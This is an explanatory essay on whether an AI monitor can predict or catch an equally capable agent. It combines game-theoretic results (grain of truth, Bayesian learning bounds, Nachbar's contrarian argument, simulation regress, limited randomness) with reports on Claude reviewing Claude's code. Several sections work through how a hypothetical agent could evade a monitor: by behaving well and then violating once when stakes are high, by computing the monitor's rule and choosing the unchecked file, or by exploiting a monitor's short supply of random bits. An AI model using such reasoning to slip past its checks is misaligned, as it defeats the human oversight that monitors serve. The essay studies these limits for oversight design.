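# Can an AI monitor reliably model an agent as capable as itself?

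## What it means to model an equally capable agent

An AI monitor is an AI system that watches another AI system, the agent, and judges or flags what it does. Companies use monitors because agents produce more work than people can read. The monitor is very often no stronger than the agent. It may be a competing product of about the same quality, or another instance of the same model. Whether such a monitor can hold accurate beliefs about its agent is partly an empirical question, which researchers now test on language models. Game theorists have studied the problem since at least the early 1990s, asking when two players who reason equally well about each other can learn to predict each other, and some of their answers are discouraging.

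Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. According to Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's language model, both writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Each change starts as a pull request, a proposed edit that has to pass review before it joins the shared code. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, Claude runs the tests, and another instance of Claude reads the change without seeing the author's conversation. More instances then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on which findings are real. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is a good result by ordinary engineering standards, but every AI reviewer in the process is Claude, and the team says that no person keeps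 a complete picture of the code in mind, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

The arrangement is common, though not yet the rule. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million pull requests that coding agents had written on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. They could detect an AI review on only 8.8% of them, or 248,641, but in 208,145 of those cases the same product had written the code and reviewed it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. (A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.)

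### What "reliably model" can mean

People who ask whether Claude can reliably model Claude may have any of three abilities in mind: prediction, recognition or a guarantee.

Game theorists usually study modeling in the sense of prediction, which the economist H. Peyton Young defines precisely in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*. Before each step *t*, the monitor makes a forecast *p*ₜ, which assigns a probability to everything the agent might do next. The agent's actual probabilities are *q*ₜ. The monitor learns to predict in the strong sense if the distance between *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ shrinks to zero as the history grows. In the weak sense, only the average squared distance has to go to zero, which allows large errors as long as they become rare. Both definitions compare the forecast with the agent's probabilities, not with the outcome. If the agent tosses a fair coin,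 a monitor that forecasts fifty-fifty has predicted it perfectly, even though it would guess about half the tosses wrong.

Recognition means telling a bad action from a good one once the monitor can see it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having models write fixes for software problems and then rate their own fixes, using automated tests to determine which fixes worked. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a better rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 when the fix appeared in a fresh context, but fell to 0.89 when the model rated the fix in the same reply in which it had written it.

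A guarantee means that the monitor catches a bad action with at least a stated probability, whatever policy the agent follows, even one the agent chose because it knows how the monitor works. An average over a test set cannot provide this, because a monitor that catches 95% of the flaws in a fixed collection may catch none from an agent that has learned what the other 5% look like.

In practice, a monitor can predict what an agent will do without recognizing that it is a mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a specification and leaves the last day out of a date range. A copy of the same model may well misread it in the same way. It could then predict the agent's code, including the mistake, and approve that code because it has made the same mistake itself. How often a same-model reviewer misses things is hard to say, but paddo's logs give a hint. In 51 cases a second model reviewed a change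 that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug. That is a large share, even though the logs are one person's record, the second model's finding decides what counts as a bug, and nobody tested whether Claude could have predicted the code.

The reverse case is easier to find. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a routine-looking one-line change to a live service. The reviewing agents flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who is logging in. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it on their own. A reviewer could reject the change by seeing what it would do, without having foreseen that anyone would write it.

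Recognition also has limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective test in which Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. The sample is hard because every bug in it had already passed the checks in use at the time.

An agent can have a performance guarantee without predicting the other players. Young describes learning rules that make no such forecast and still do about as well, on average, as the best fixed action would have in hindsight, no matter how the others behave.

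### What "equally capable" can mean

"Equally capable" is also hard to define. In theoretical work, two players are equals when their strategies come from the same class of programs. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), each player assumes that the others' strategies belong to some class, and the problem is to find a rich class that also contains each player's own best strategy. In principle, any strategy open to the agent is then open to the monitor as well. But this definition ignores computing time, and a class that holds every computable strategy includes programs that would need longer than the age of the universe to choose a move.

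An equal computing budget is a much more practical idea. Budgets matter a good deal to real monitors, since two copies of one model are hardly equals if one had a week to act and the other has a minute to check. Anthropic puts its average code review at around 20 minutes and $15 to $25. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a far larger job, in which the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI systems read them, and still had doubts about whether those systems were telling it the truth.

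Experimenters often match models by benchmark score because scores are easy to look up, but equal scores don't show how much two models' errors overlap. Two models that each get 80% of a test right may miss the same questions, in which case neither can correct the other on that test. They may also miss entirely different questions, so that at least one of them gets each question right.

The closest match available is a model with the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds to a given input. Even with the same weights, results can still differ. Khullar and colleagues got the scores of 0.99 and 0.89 by changing only where the code stood in the conversation. Models with the same brand name don't necessarily have the same weights, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that their same-product pairs may not share an underlying model.

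The theorems mostly concern players from the same class, while the experiments mostly use models with similar scores or identical weights. A result about one kind of equality may not hold for another, so it is worth checking which kind each result covers.

### The audit game

A small game illustrates the strategic side of the problem. An agent must put a flaw in one of two files, A or B, and the monitor has time to check only one. They choose simultaneously, and afterwards each learns what the other did. The monitor wins if it checks the flawed file, and otherwise the agent wins. The winner scores 1 and the loser scores 0.

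| | Agent puts the flaw in A | Agent puts the flaw in B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor checks A | monitor 1, agent 0 | monitor 0, agent 1 |
| Monitor checks B | monitor 0, agent 1 | monitor 1, agent 0 |

This game is called Matching Pennies, and Wyeth and colleagues use it with the same payoffs. No fixed choice is safe. If the monitor always checks A, an agent that notices will always use B, and the monitor will score nothing. Likewise, a monitor that notices the agent always uses A will catch it every time. A more complicated schedule, such as alternating between the files or checking A on prime-numbered days, takes longer to work out, but an opponent who does so can then win every round.

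A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, a player might gain by changing, but by no more than a small amount epsilon. In each of the four cells of the table, the loser would rather have chosen the other file. So no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium of a single round, both sides choose at random.

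The audit game assumes a conflict that much real oversight lacks. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a less adversarial setting, in which an agent decides whether to act or ask while a human decides whether to trust or oversee. It proves that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the agent cannot gain from acting more autonomously in a way that leaves the human worse off. That is a reasonable model of an agent that makes honest mistakes. The audit game models an agent that would prefer the monitor to look elsewhere, which is the case where a wrong belief does the monitor the most harm.

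### Learning a strategy from its history

In a repeated game, the same two players meet round after round, and each can learn from what has happened so far. A strategy (for an AI system, its policy) then maps every possible history to probabilities for the next action.

A Bayesian monitor starts with a list of strategies the agent might use. Suppose there are three: always choose file A, always choose file B, and toss a fair coin in every round. The prior is the weight the monitor gives each strategy before seeing anything, for instance 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The mixture is the average of the probabilities under each strategy, weighted by the prior. Here it gives file A a probability of 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

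After each round, the monitor multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior. If the first flaw turns up in B, the weight on "always A" drops to zero and the other two candidates have weight 1/2 each, so the mixture now gives B a probability of 3/4. Bayes-optimal play means choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under one's current beliefs, counting both present and future rounds. In this example, none of the three candidates reacts to the monitor, so Bayes-optimal play means checking the file more likely to contain the next flaw.

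This works quickly when the agent is on the list. If the agent always uses B, the monitor gives B a probability of 99.9% after ten rounds.

Now suppose the agent can do this arithmetic as well as the monitor can. It computes which file the monitor will check and puts the flaw in the other one. In the first round the monitor considers A and B equally likely, and we assume it breaks ties by checking A. The agent puts the flaw in B, which rules out "always A". The monitor then considers B more likely and checks it, but the agent puts the flaw in A, which rules out "always B". Both hypotheses now have a weight of zero, which leaves all the weight on the coin toss. In every later round the monitor forecasts even odds, checks A, and misses a flaw in B. More evidence cannot help, because a weight of zero stays zero when multiplied. The monitor's prior gave no weight to the agent's actual strategy,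 which game theorists describe as lacking a grain of truth.

Adding the missing strategy to the list is not enough, because it also changes the monitor's choices. The agent's choices depend on the monitor's, so the strategy that the monitor has to learn changes too. As Young puts it, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned". The same is true of the agent, which is trying to learn about the monitor.

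## The grain of truth condition

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players whose priors all have the grain of truth that the monitor in the last example lacked. The same players repeat a game forever. Each player sees what the others did in every round, knows its own payoffs, and values later rewards somewhat less than earlier ones. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer showed that the players' forecasts of future play become accurate over time, and that their play comes to resemble that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, for any epsilon above zero.

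The equilibrium follows from accurate forecasts. Once a Bayes-optimal player's beliefs about the coming rounds are nearly right, it can gain little by changing its strategy (apart from a complication, discussed below, about situations that never arise). Wyeth and colleagues point out that players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

In the audit game, both players would end up close to tossing a fair coin every round, so the monitor would forecast correctly and still miss about half the flaws.

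The theorem does not identify a particular equilibrium. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, notes that play may stay near one equilibrium for a while and later move near another. Levy also answered a question that Kalai and Lehrer had left open, showing that play need not eventually resemble an exact equilibrium. In Levy's six-player example, most of the players are wrong about one player's action by a tiny amount δ³, and four of them shift their own play by the much larger amount δ. The errors shrink fast enough for every prior to contain a grain of truth, but the shifts shrink so slowly that the infinite run of play never matches any exact equilibrium. This is a minor limitation for oversight, because the example needs specially chosen payoffs and Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches exact equilibria over any fixed number of coming rounds.

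### Merging of opinions

The forecasting half of the theorem builds on work by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. In 1962 they proved that two observers with different priors who watch the same stream of data will come to agree about the future, if neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes this condition as agreement on what events are possible. In the case of a monitor, the agent's real behaviour takes the place of one observer. The condition, called absolute continuity, is then that the monitor gives some probability to every event that has a real chance of happening.

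QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, proves that under absolute continuity, the monitor's probabilities for future events approach the real ones. The proof takes the real probability of the history so far and divides it by the probability the monitor gave it, updating this ratio after each round. Under absolute continuity, the ratio settles at a positive, finite number. It couldn't settle if the monitor's probabilities stayed far from the real ones, because new events would keep moving it.

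The theorem covers the entire infinite future, not just the next round. In the lecture's simulation, a sceptic starts by thinking a coin has an 11% chance of landing heads, and an optimist starts at 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But they still give probabilities 23 points apart to some long-run events, such as the eventual share of heads falling below a certain value.

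That simulation also shows that absolute continuity can fail with little harm. The sceptic spreads its prior smoothly over every possible bias, so it gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 65%, even though that outcome is certain. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem therefore does not apply, yet the sceptic's forecasts for the next toss still approach 65%.

A grain of truth is a stricter condition than absolute continuity. Levy defines it as requiring the monitor's belief to be a mixture that contains the true process with some fixed share λ. No event can then be more than 1/λ times as likely in reality as in the monitor's view, whereas absolute continuity sets no such limit. Suppose an agent picks the time of its first violation at random, complying for exactly *t* rounds with probability 1/2ᵗ⁺¹, while the monitor believes the probability is 2/3ᵗ⁺¹. Absolute continuity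 holds because the monitor gives every value of *t* a positive probability. But the ratio of the true probability to the believed one is 1.5ᵗ⁺¹/2, which grows without limit as *t* increases, so the belief contains no grain of truth.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs only absolute continuity. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) replaced this with a slightly looser condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The grain of truth condition is stricter than either, but it puts a numerical limit on the monitor's error.

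### A bound on total error

The derivation is short, and Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, gives it in full. Let *w* be the prior weight of the agent's true strategy. For any history *h*, let *Q*(*h*) be the probability of *h* under that strategy and *P*(*h*) its probability under the monitor's mixture. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is *w* × *Q*(*h*). So

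*P*(*h*) ≥ *w* × *Q*(*h*), and therefore ln(*Q*(*h*)/*P*(*h*)) ≤ ln(1/*w*).

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its rounds, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each round. The term for round *t* is ln(*q*ₜ/*p*ₜ), where *q*ₜ is the agent's real probability of doing what it did and *p*ₜ is the monitor's forecast of it. Now average each term over everything the agent might have done in that round, using the agent's real probabilities. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Adding up the rounds gives

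expected total KL divergence ≤ ln(1/*w*).

The bound holds even over infinitely many rounds. An infinite sum of positive terms can stay below a fixed limit only if the terms shrink towards zero, so the forecast converges to the truth. The argument also holds if the monitor's actions affect the agent, with *Q* and *P* becoming probabilities given those actions. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) sets up a mixture this way for a predictor that also acts.

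The bound is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Because it is logarithmic, it grows slowly as the prior weight shrinks. If a strategy has a weight of one in a million, the monitor's total loss over its whole life is at most 13.8 nats, and halving the weight raises that limit by only 0.69. At the other extreme, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that a predictor that gives the truth a weight of 1 never makes a mistake. Hutter also uses the bound to show that the expected number of rounds in which the forecast misses by more than ε is at most ln(1/*w*)/ε². For a weight of one in a million and misses of more than 0.1, that limit is 1,382 rounds.

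Nobody can read *w* off a language model, so these numbers are not available for a real monitor. If the true strategy is not on the list, the same algebra works for any strategy that is, but the bound gains an extra term, the total KL divergence between that strategy and the truth. If that strategy is slightly wrong in every round, this term keeps growing and the bound no longer limits the total error.

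### Ten compliant rounds

A monitor might face an agent that either complies with or violates a rule in each round. Suppose the monitor gives weight 1/2 to "always complies" and divides the other half among the strategies "complies for *t* rounds, then violates from then on", with weight 1/2ᵗ⁺² for each *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on). The monitor then has a grain of truth whichever of these strategies the agent follows, because each has positive weight.

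Suppose the agent complies for ten rounds. That rules out every strategy with an earlier violation. "Always complies" still has its original weight of 1/2, and the strategies with ten or more compliant rounds have 1/2¹¹ between them. The strategy that violates in round eleven has 1/2¹². After rescaling, the monitor's forecast of a violation in round eleven is

(1/2¹²) / (1/2 + 1/2¹¹) = 1/2,050,

or about 0.05%. If the agent then violates, the monitor's log loss for the round, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is ln 2,050 = 7.63 nats. The loss over all rounds is ln(2¹²) = 8.32 nats, exactly the bound. The ten compliant rounds cost 0.69 nats between them, and the rounds after the violation cost nothing, because only one strategy is left.

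| Compliant rounds before the violation | Forecast of a violation in the next round | Loss in the round of the violation (nats) | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 4.19 | 4.85 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 7.63 | 8.32 |
| 20 | 0.00005% | 14.56 | 15.25 |

So the monitor satisfies the theorem and is still almost certain that the agent will comply in the round when it finally does not. The longer the agent waits, the more confident the monitor is in this wrong prediction. The theorem limits the total error, but nearly all of that error can fall on a single round.

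A different prior would not solve this. The weights on the possible times of a first violation can add up to at most 1, so they must shrink towards zero as *t* grows. If "always complies" has any fixed positive weight, the forecast of a first violation must eventually shrink towards zero too. A monitor could instead give no weight to "always complies" and use Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of a first violation at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* compliant rounds. After ten rounds that is a much more cautious 8.3%. But if the agent always complies, this monitor's total loss grows without limit, because its forecast of a violation falls too slowly. A monitor cannot both keep its total loss finite against an agent that always complies and keep its forecast of a violation high enough that a late one adds only a modest loss.

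The monitor also learns very little about future rounds from ten rounds of good behaviour. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds the error that remains after a given history, for a predictor whose list contains every computable process. The bounds depend on how much the history reveals about the true process. In the example it reveals almost nothing, because an agent that will violate in round eleven has so far behaved exactly like one that never will. Applying the ln(1/*w*) bound afresh after round ten, with the updated weight of 1/2,050, lowers the limit on future loss only from 8.32 nats to 7.63. Chernov and colleagues also point out that, for a list this rich, theory provides little useful information about accuracy at any particular moment.

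Results about the speed of convergence leave the same gap. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), absolute continuity makes near-term forecasts converge at a rate of 1/√*t* "with density one". The rate may fail in some rounds, as long as their share of all rounds shrinks to zero, so a single first violation could easily be one of the exceptions.

A monitor's estimate of how likely a rare behaviour is can be wrong by a large factor. Hutter gives an example with two candidates. Under the true one, the chance of an event in round *t* is 1/(2*t*³), and under the false one it is 1/(2*t*²). The event most likely soon stops happening under either candidate, so a long quiet history can't separate them, and the false one keeps a substantial share of the weight. The forecast's absolute error still shrinks to zero, because both probabilities do. But if the candidates start with equal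 weight and the event never occurs, the forecast after a thousand rounds is more than 400 times too high. This error is on the side of caution, but it would still badly mislead a monitor that has to decide which of many rare risks to check.

The bound is much more useful for recurring behaviour. If a monitor meets the grain of truth condition, an agent that takes the same shortcut every week can surprise it only a limited number of times before the monitor expects the shortcut. The condition offers little protection against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high enough to make one violation worthwhile.

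### Situations that never arise

A monitor learns about what happens, which depends partly on its own choices. Suppose a full check lowers the monitor's payoff by 0.2 and a missed violation lowers it by 1. Its prior gives 99% weight to an agent that complies when checked and violates when unchecked, and 1% to one that complies either way. The actual agent always complies, so the prior contains a grain of truth.

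If the monitor skips a single check, it saves 0.2 but expects to lose 0.99, a net loss of 0.79. Skipping could also reveal that the agent is harmless, which would save 0.2 in every later round. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, those savings total 19.8, but a 1% chance of getting them adds only about 0.2 to the value of skipping. So the Bayes-optimal monitor checks. The agent complies, as both candidates predicted, so the monitor's weights don't change and it checks again in every later round. Its forecasts of what it will see are all correct, but it stays 99% sure that the agent would do harm if unchecked, which is false.

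Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts them. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion still holds here, because it concerns only the resulting play. The same constant checks and constant compliance would occur in a Nash equilibrium where the agent would violate if unchecked. The actual agent has a different strategy, though, and the monitor could save 0.2 a round if it knew that.

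The problem can be worse when the players also have to learn the rules of their environment. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that one wrong action may then do permanent damage. A Bayes-optimal player may avoid any action it thinks carries that risk and never find out whether the risk is real, even though its prior contains a grain of truth.

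Wrong beliefs of this kind can also make the monitor too trusting. For example, an agent might be one that would misuse the passwords to a live service, but has never had them. If the monitor begins 99% confident that the agent would handle them safely, and nothing else it sees bears on the question, it will still be 99% confident after a million rounds of other work. The ln(1/*w*) bound still holds, because no round has tested that belief. To learn more, the monitor would need to see the agent in a situation similar to having the passwords.

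### A class that contains its own best replies

Kalai and Lehrer assume that the players' priors contain a grain of truth, but do not say where such priors would come from. A player facing a fixed opponent can mostly meet the condition by considering a long enough list of possible strategies. When both players are learning, each plays a best reply to its own beliefs, so each player's list must also include the other's best reply.

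Leike and colleagues give a small example where this works. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They repeat the game forever. A grim-trigger strategy cooperates until *t* rounds have passed or the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class has one such strategy for every *t*, including zero and infinity.

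If a player is sure that its opponent uses some strategy in this class but doesn't know which, its own best strategy is also a grim-trigger strategy. Once either of them has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Until then, both have always cooperated, and the player only has to decide how long to wait before defecting. This holds for every prior over the class, so two Bayes-optimal players that put positive weight on all its members have a grain of truth. They either cooperate forever or, after some finite number of rounds, defect forever.

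Leike and colleagues state that the property fails once we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and a player divides nearly all its weight evenly between "always defect" and tit-for-tat, with very small weights on everything else. The player must decide whether to defect in the first round.

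Against "always defect", defecting in the first round earns 1 instead of 0, a gain of 1. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 instead of 3, but tit-for-tat then defects in the second round. The player does best to cooperate in that round anyway, accepting 0 instead of 3, so that both players cooperate from the third round on. The net effect is 2 − 0.9 × 3, a loss of 0.7. At even odds, the gain of 1 outweighs the loss of 0.7, so the player should defect in the first round. If it then sees that the other player cooperated in that round, it should cooperate from the second round on.

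No strategy in the enlarged class behaves like this. Grim-trigger strategies never return to cooperation after defecting, and tit-for-tat never defects first. A second player of the same kind would therefore assign zero probability to the strategy it faces. Adding the new strategy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the larger class allows new priors, and the best replies to those priors must also be in the class.

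Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two equally powerful Bayesian players cannot both meet that requirement when each is the other's environment.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayes-optimal strategies for beliefs over that same class. For the players' beliefs, Wyeth and colleagues require only absolute continuity when the players know the game, but positive weight on the truth when they must also learn the game.

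The problem would be easy if the class did not have to be large. For any Nash equilibrium, each player's list could contain only the other's equilibrium strategy. Each player's best reply would then be on the other's list, but neither would have anything to learn. The class of all possible strategies contains every best reply, but it is too large to list, so no prior can give every member positive weight. A useful class has to lie in between. Nachbar, and Foster and Young, proved that no class can meet certain reasonable-looking sets of demands. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years for anyone to find a non-trivial class that works, with the help of reflective oracles.

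## Simulation, self-reference and who moves last

The most direct way to predict what a program will do is to run it. In the audit game, a monitor with a copy of the agent could run the copy and see which file it picks. But if the agent predicts the monitor the same way, its copy starts by running a copy of the monitor, which starts by running another copy of the agent, and so on. Neither program ever chooses a file. A faster computer would not help, because the chain of simulations never ends.

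In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a simple program that plays the prisoner's dilemma without getting stuck in endless simulation. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other player. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of stopping at each step, so it eventually ends (with ε = 5%, after 19 simulations on average). The innermost simulated program then cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

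Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this stops working with three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts nearly two new runs on average, and the number of runs can grow without limit. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go.

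In the audit game, the same trick lets both programs finish but doesn't help the monitor. Suppose each program picks a file by coin toss with probability ε and otherwise simulates the other. After simulating, the monitor checks the file that the simulated agent picked, and the agent uses the file that the simulated monitor did not pick. The simulated agent draws its own random numbers, so its choice is independent of the real agent's. The monitor therefore finds half the flaws, as it would by tossing a coin at the start.

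A monitor could try to prove what the agent will do without running it, although Cooper and colleagues note that this may be impossible if the agent is a large neural network. In theory, a reflective oracle also stops the regress, because it can answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle.

### A strategy that always does the opposite

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) gives a short argument that covers every method of prediction, with or without simulation. A forecasting rule turns the history of the audit game into a probability *p* that the flaw will be in file A in the next round. For any such rule, one strategy for the agent is to work out *p* after each history and put the flaw in B if *p* is above 1/2, in A if *p* is below 1/2, and in either file if *p* is exactly 1/2.

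The agent's real probability of using A is therefore 0 whenever the forecast is above 1/2, and 1 whenever it is below. This happens after every history, so the forecast's error never falls below 1/2. Since the argument works for any rule, no rule can learn to predict every strategy.

For example, suppose the monitor uses Laplace's rule. It estimates the probability that the next flaw will be in A as (past flaws in A + 1) / (past rounds + 2), then checks the file more likely to contain the flaw. In a tie, the monitor checks A, so the agent puts the flaw in the other file.

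| Round | Forecast for A | Monitor checks | Agent puts the flaw in | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | B | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | B | A | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | A | B | 1/2 |

The agent is alternating between the files, and a monitor with a slightly better rule would notice. But an agent contradicting that better rule would follow a different strategy, which would not alternate in this way.

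The argument constructs a strategy to defeat a given prediction rule, but it doesn't show that any single strategy defeats every rule. A second monitor with access to the first one's rule could run it, reverse the result, and predict this agent perfectly. The argument also doesn't show that a real agent would ever play such a strategy. Nachbar's main theorem makes the problem harder to dismiss. It shows that in many games, if players can learn to predict every strategy in a reasonable-looking set, at least one player will have no best reply inside that set.

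### What the contrary agent needs

In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar argument in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* to claim that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. A person who badly wants not to be predicted, and who can work out the prediction, will do something else. Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that this argument assumes a good deal about what each side can do. The contrary agent in the audit game likewise has to know the monitor's rule, have enough computing power to run it, and have a motive to contradict it. The monitor's choice must also contain no hidden randomness. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can no longer count on beating the monitor every time.

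An agent that does not know the rule cannot work out *p*. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that a predictor can seal its prediction in an envelope and open it only after the event. That stops an agent from reading the prediction, but not from repeating the calculation behind it. An agent with the same weights as the monitor already has most of the rule, though it would still need the instructions and history that the monitor received. A monitor from a different model family is safer in this respect.

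The agent also has to finish running the rule before it acts. Laplace's rule only involves counting, so almost any agent could do that. But if the monitor forecasts by running the agent in full, the monitor's run takes more steps than the agent's. If the agent also runs the monitor in full, the agent's run has to take more steps than the monitor's. The two runs can't each be longer than the other, so at least one will fail to finish.

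Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed both sides could do enough calculation. If the predictor finishes and the other side does not, the prediction comes true. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess. If neither side has a limit, both keep calculating forever. So two systems with exactly equal computing budgets cannot fully simulate each other. This offers little protection, though, because a slightly larger budget may be enough for one to simulate the other, and the agent may find a shortcut that predicts the monitor's choice without a full simulation.

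Hidden randomness protects the monitor in a different way. If the monitor chooses which file to inspect by tossing a coin the agent can't see, it finds half the flaws on average, whatever the agent does. Its forecasts don't improve, because the agent can still put the flaw in whichever file the forecast makes less likely. The forecast is therefore still wrong by at least 1/2, but the agent no longer gains anything from making it wrong.

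The monitor needs many random bits for this. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) prove that if one player has fewer than *n*(1 − γ) random bits for *n* rounds, the other has a strategy that earns at least γ per round on average, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent facing a monitor with fewer than 900 random bits could therefore expect to win at least 55% of the time. The agent would list every sequence of choices that the monitor's bits could produce, bet on the majority choice in each round, and cross off the sequences that turned out wrong.

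With 900 bits, that list could have 2⁹⁰⁰ entries, too many for any computer to handle. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players have realistic limits on computing time, a much shorter secret seed is enough, as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. If they don't, *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that an efficient player can gain a noticeable advantage over an opponent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A monitor can use a secret seed even against a copy of itself, because copying the weights does not copy the seed.

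Few agents would avoid prediction for its own sake, but any agent that gains when a check misses a flaw has a motive to avoid it. An agent that puts the flaw in file B because it misread the specification for B has no such motive. Its strategy stays the same when the monitor's forecast changes, so a monitor whose prior contains a grain of truth (a nonzero probability on the agent's actual strategy) can learn that strategy from the agent's behavior.

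More computing power does not remove every limit. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines a device as anything that someone can set up in various ways and that then gives a yes-or-no answer. One device infers another if, for each yes-or-no question about the other's answer, some setting guarantees a correct reply. Wolpert proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if every setting of one can be combined with every setting of the other.

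The proof closely resembles the audit game. If the monitor can infer the agent, some setting makes the monitor's answer always equal to the agent's. If the agent can infer the monitor, some setting makes the agent's answer always the opposite of the monitor's. With both settings in place, the answers would have to be both equal and opposite, which is impossible. The theorem rules out only mutual inference, so one device may still be able to infer the other, and which one it is can depend on things other than capability.

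### Equal capability, unequal position

In the audit game the two sides choose simultaneously, but real monitors can often wait until the agent has acted. If the monitor could see where the agent had put the flaw before choosing a file, it would win every round. It would not need to predict the agent's choice, and the agent could no longer change that choice in response.

A more realistic monitor sees the finished files but not where the flaw is. If it has time to read both, it doesn't need to predict anything, though it still has to recognize the flaw. If it has time to read only one, it still has to guess which. Moving last also helps only if the monitor can still stop the action, so the agent has to wait for approval before anything takes effect.

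Some finished actions are far easier to judge than others. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take years of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Deciding whether a chess move is the best one can take about as much searching as finding it did. In cases like the chess move, a monitor with the same ability and time as the agent has no advantage over it, and may well miss whatever the agent missed.

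For some questions about programs, no method works in every case. Cooper and colleagues faced such a question when they wanted to penalise programs whose output depended on private random numbers. No algorithm can always detect this dependence, so they test instead whether a program reads those numbers at all. This test is stricter than necessary, since a program might read the numbers and ignore them, but it is easy to apply. A monitor could similarly accept only work in a form it can check, though it would then reject some good work.

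Monitors may also be able to rerun the agent from a saved state. A rerun with the same random numbers repeats the agent's choice exactly, while reruns with new ones sample from the probabilities that a perfect forecast would give. Sampling works well for common behaviour but can miss rare actions. An action that the agent takes one time in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand reruns, and it takes about 3,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

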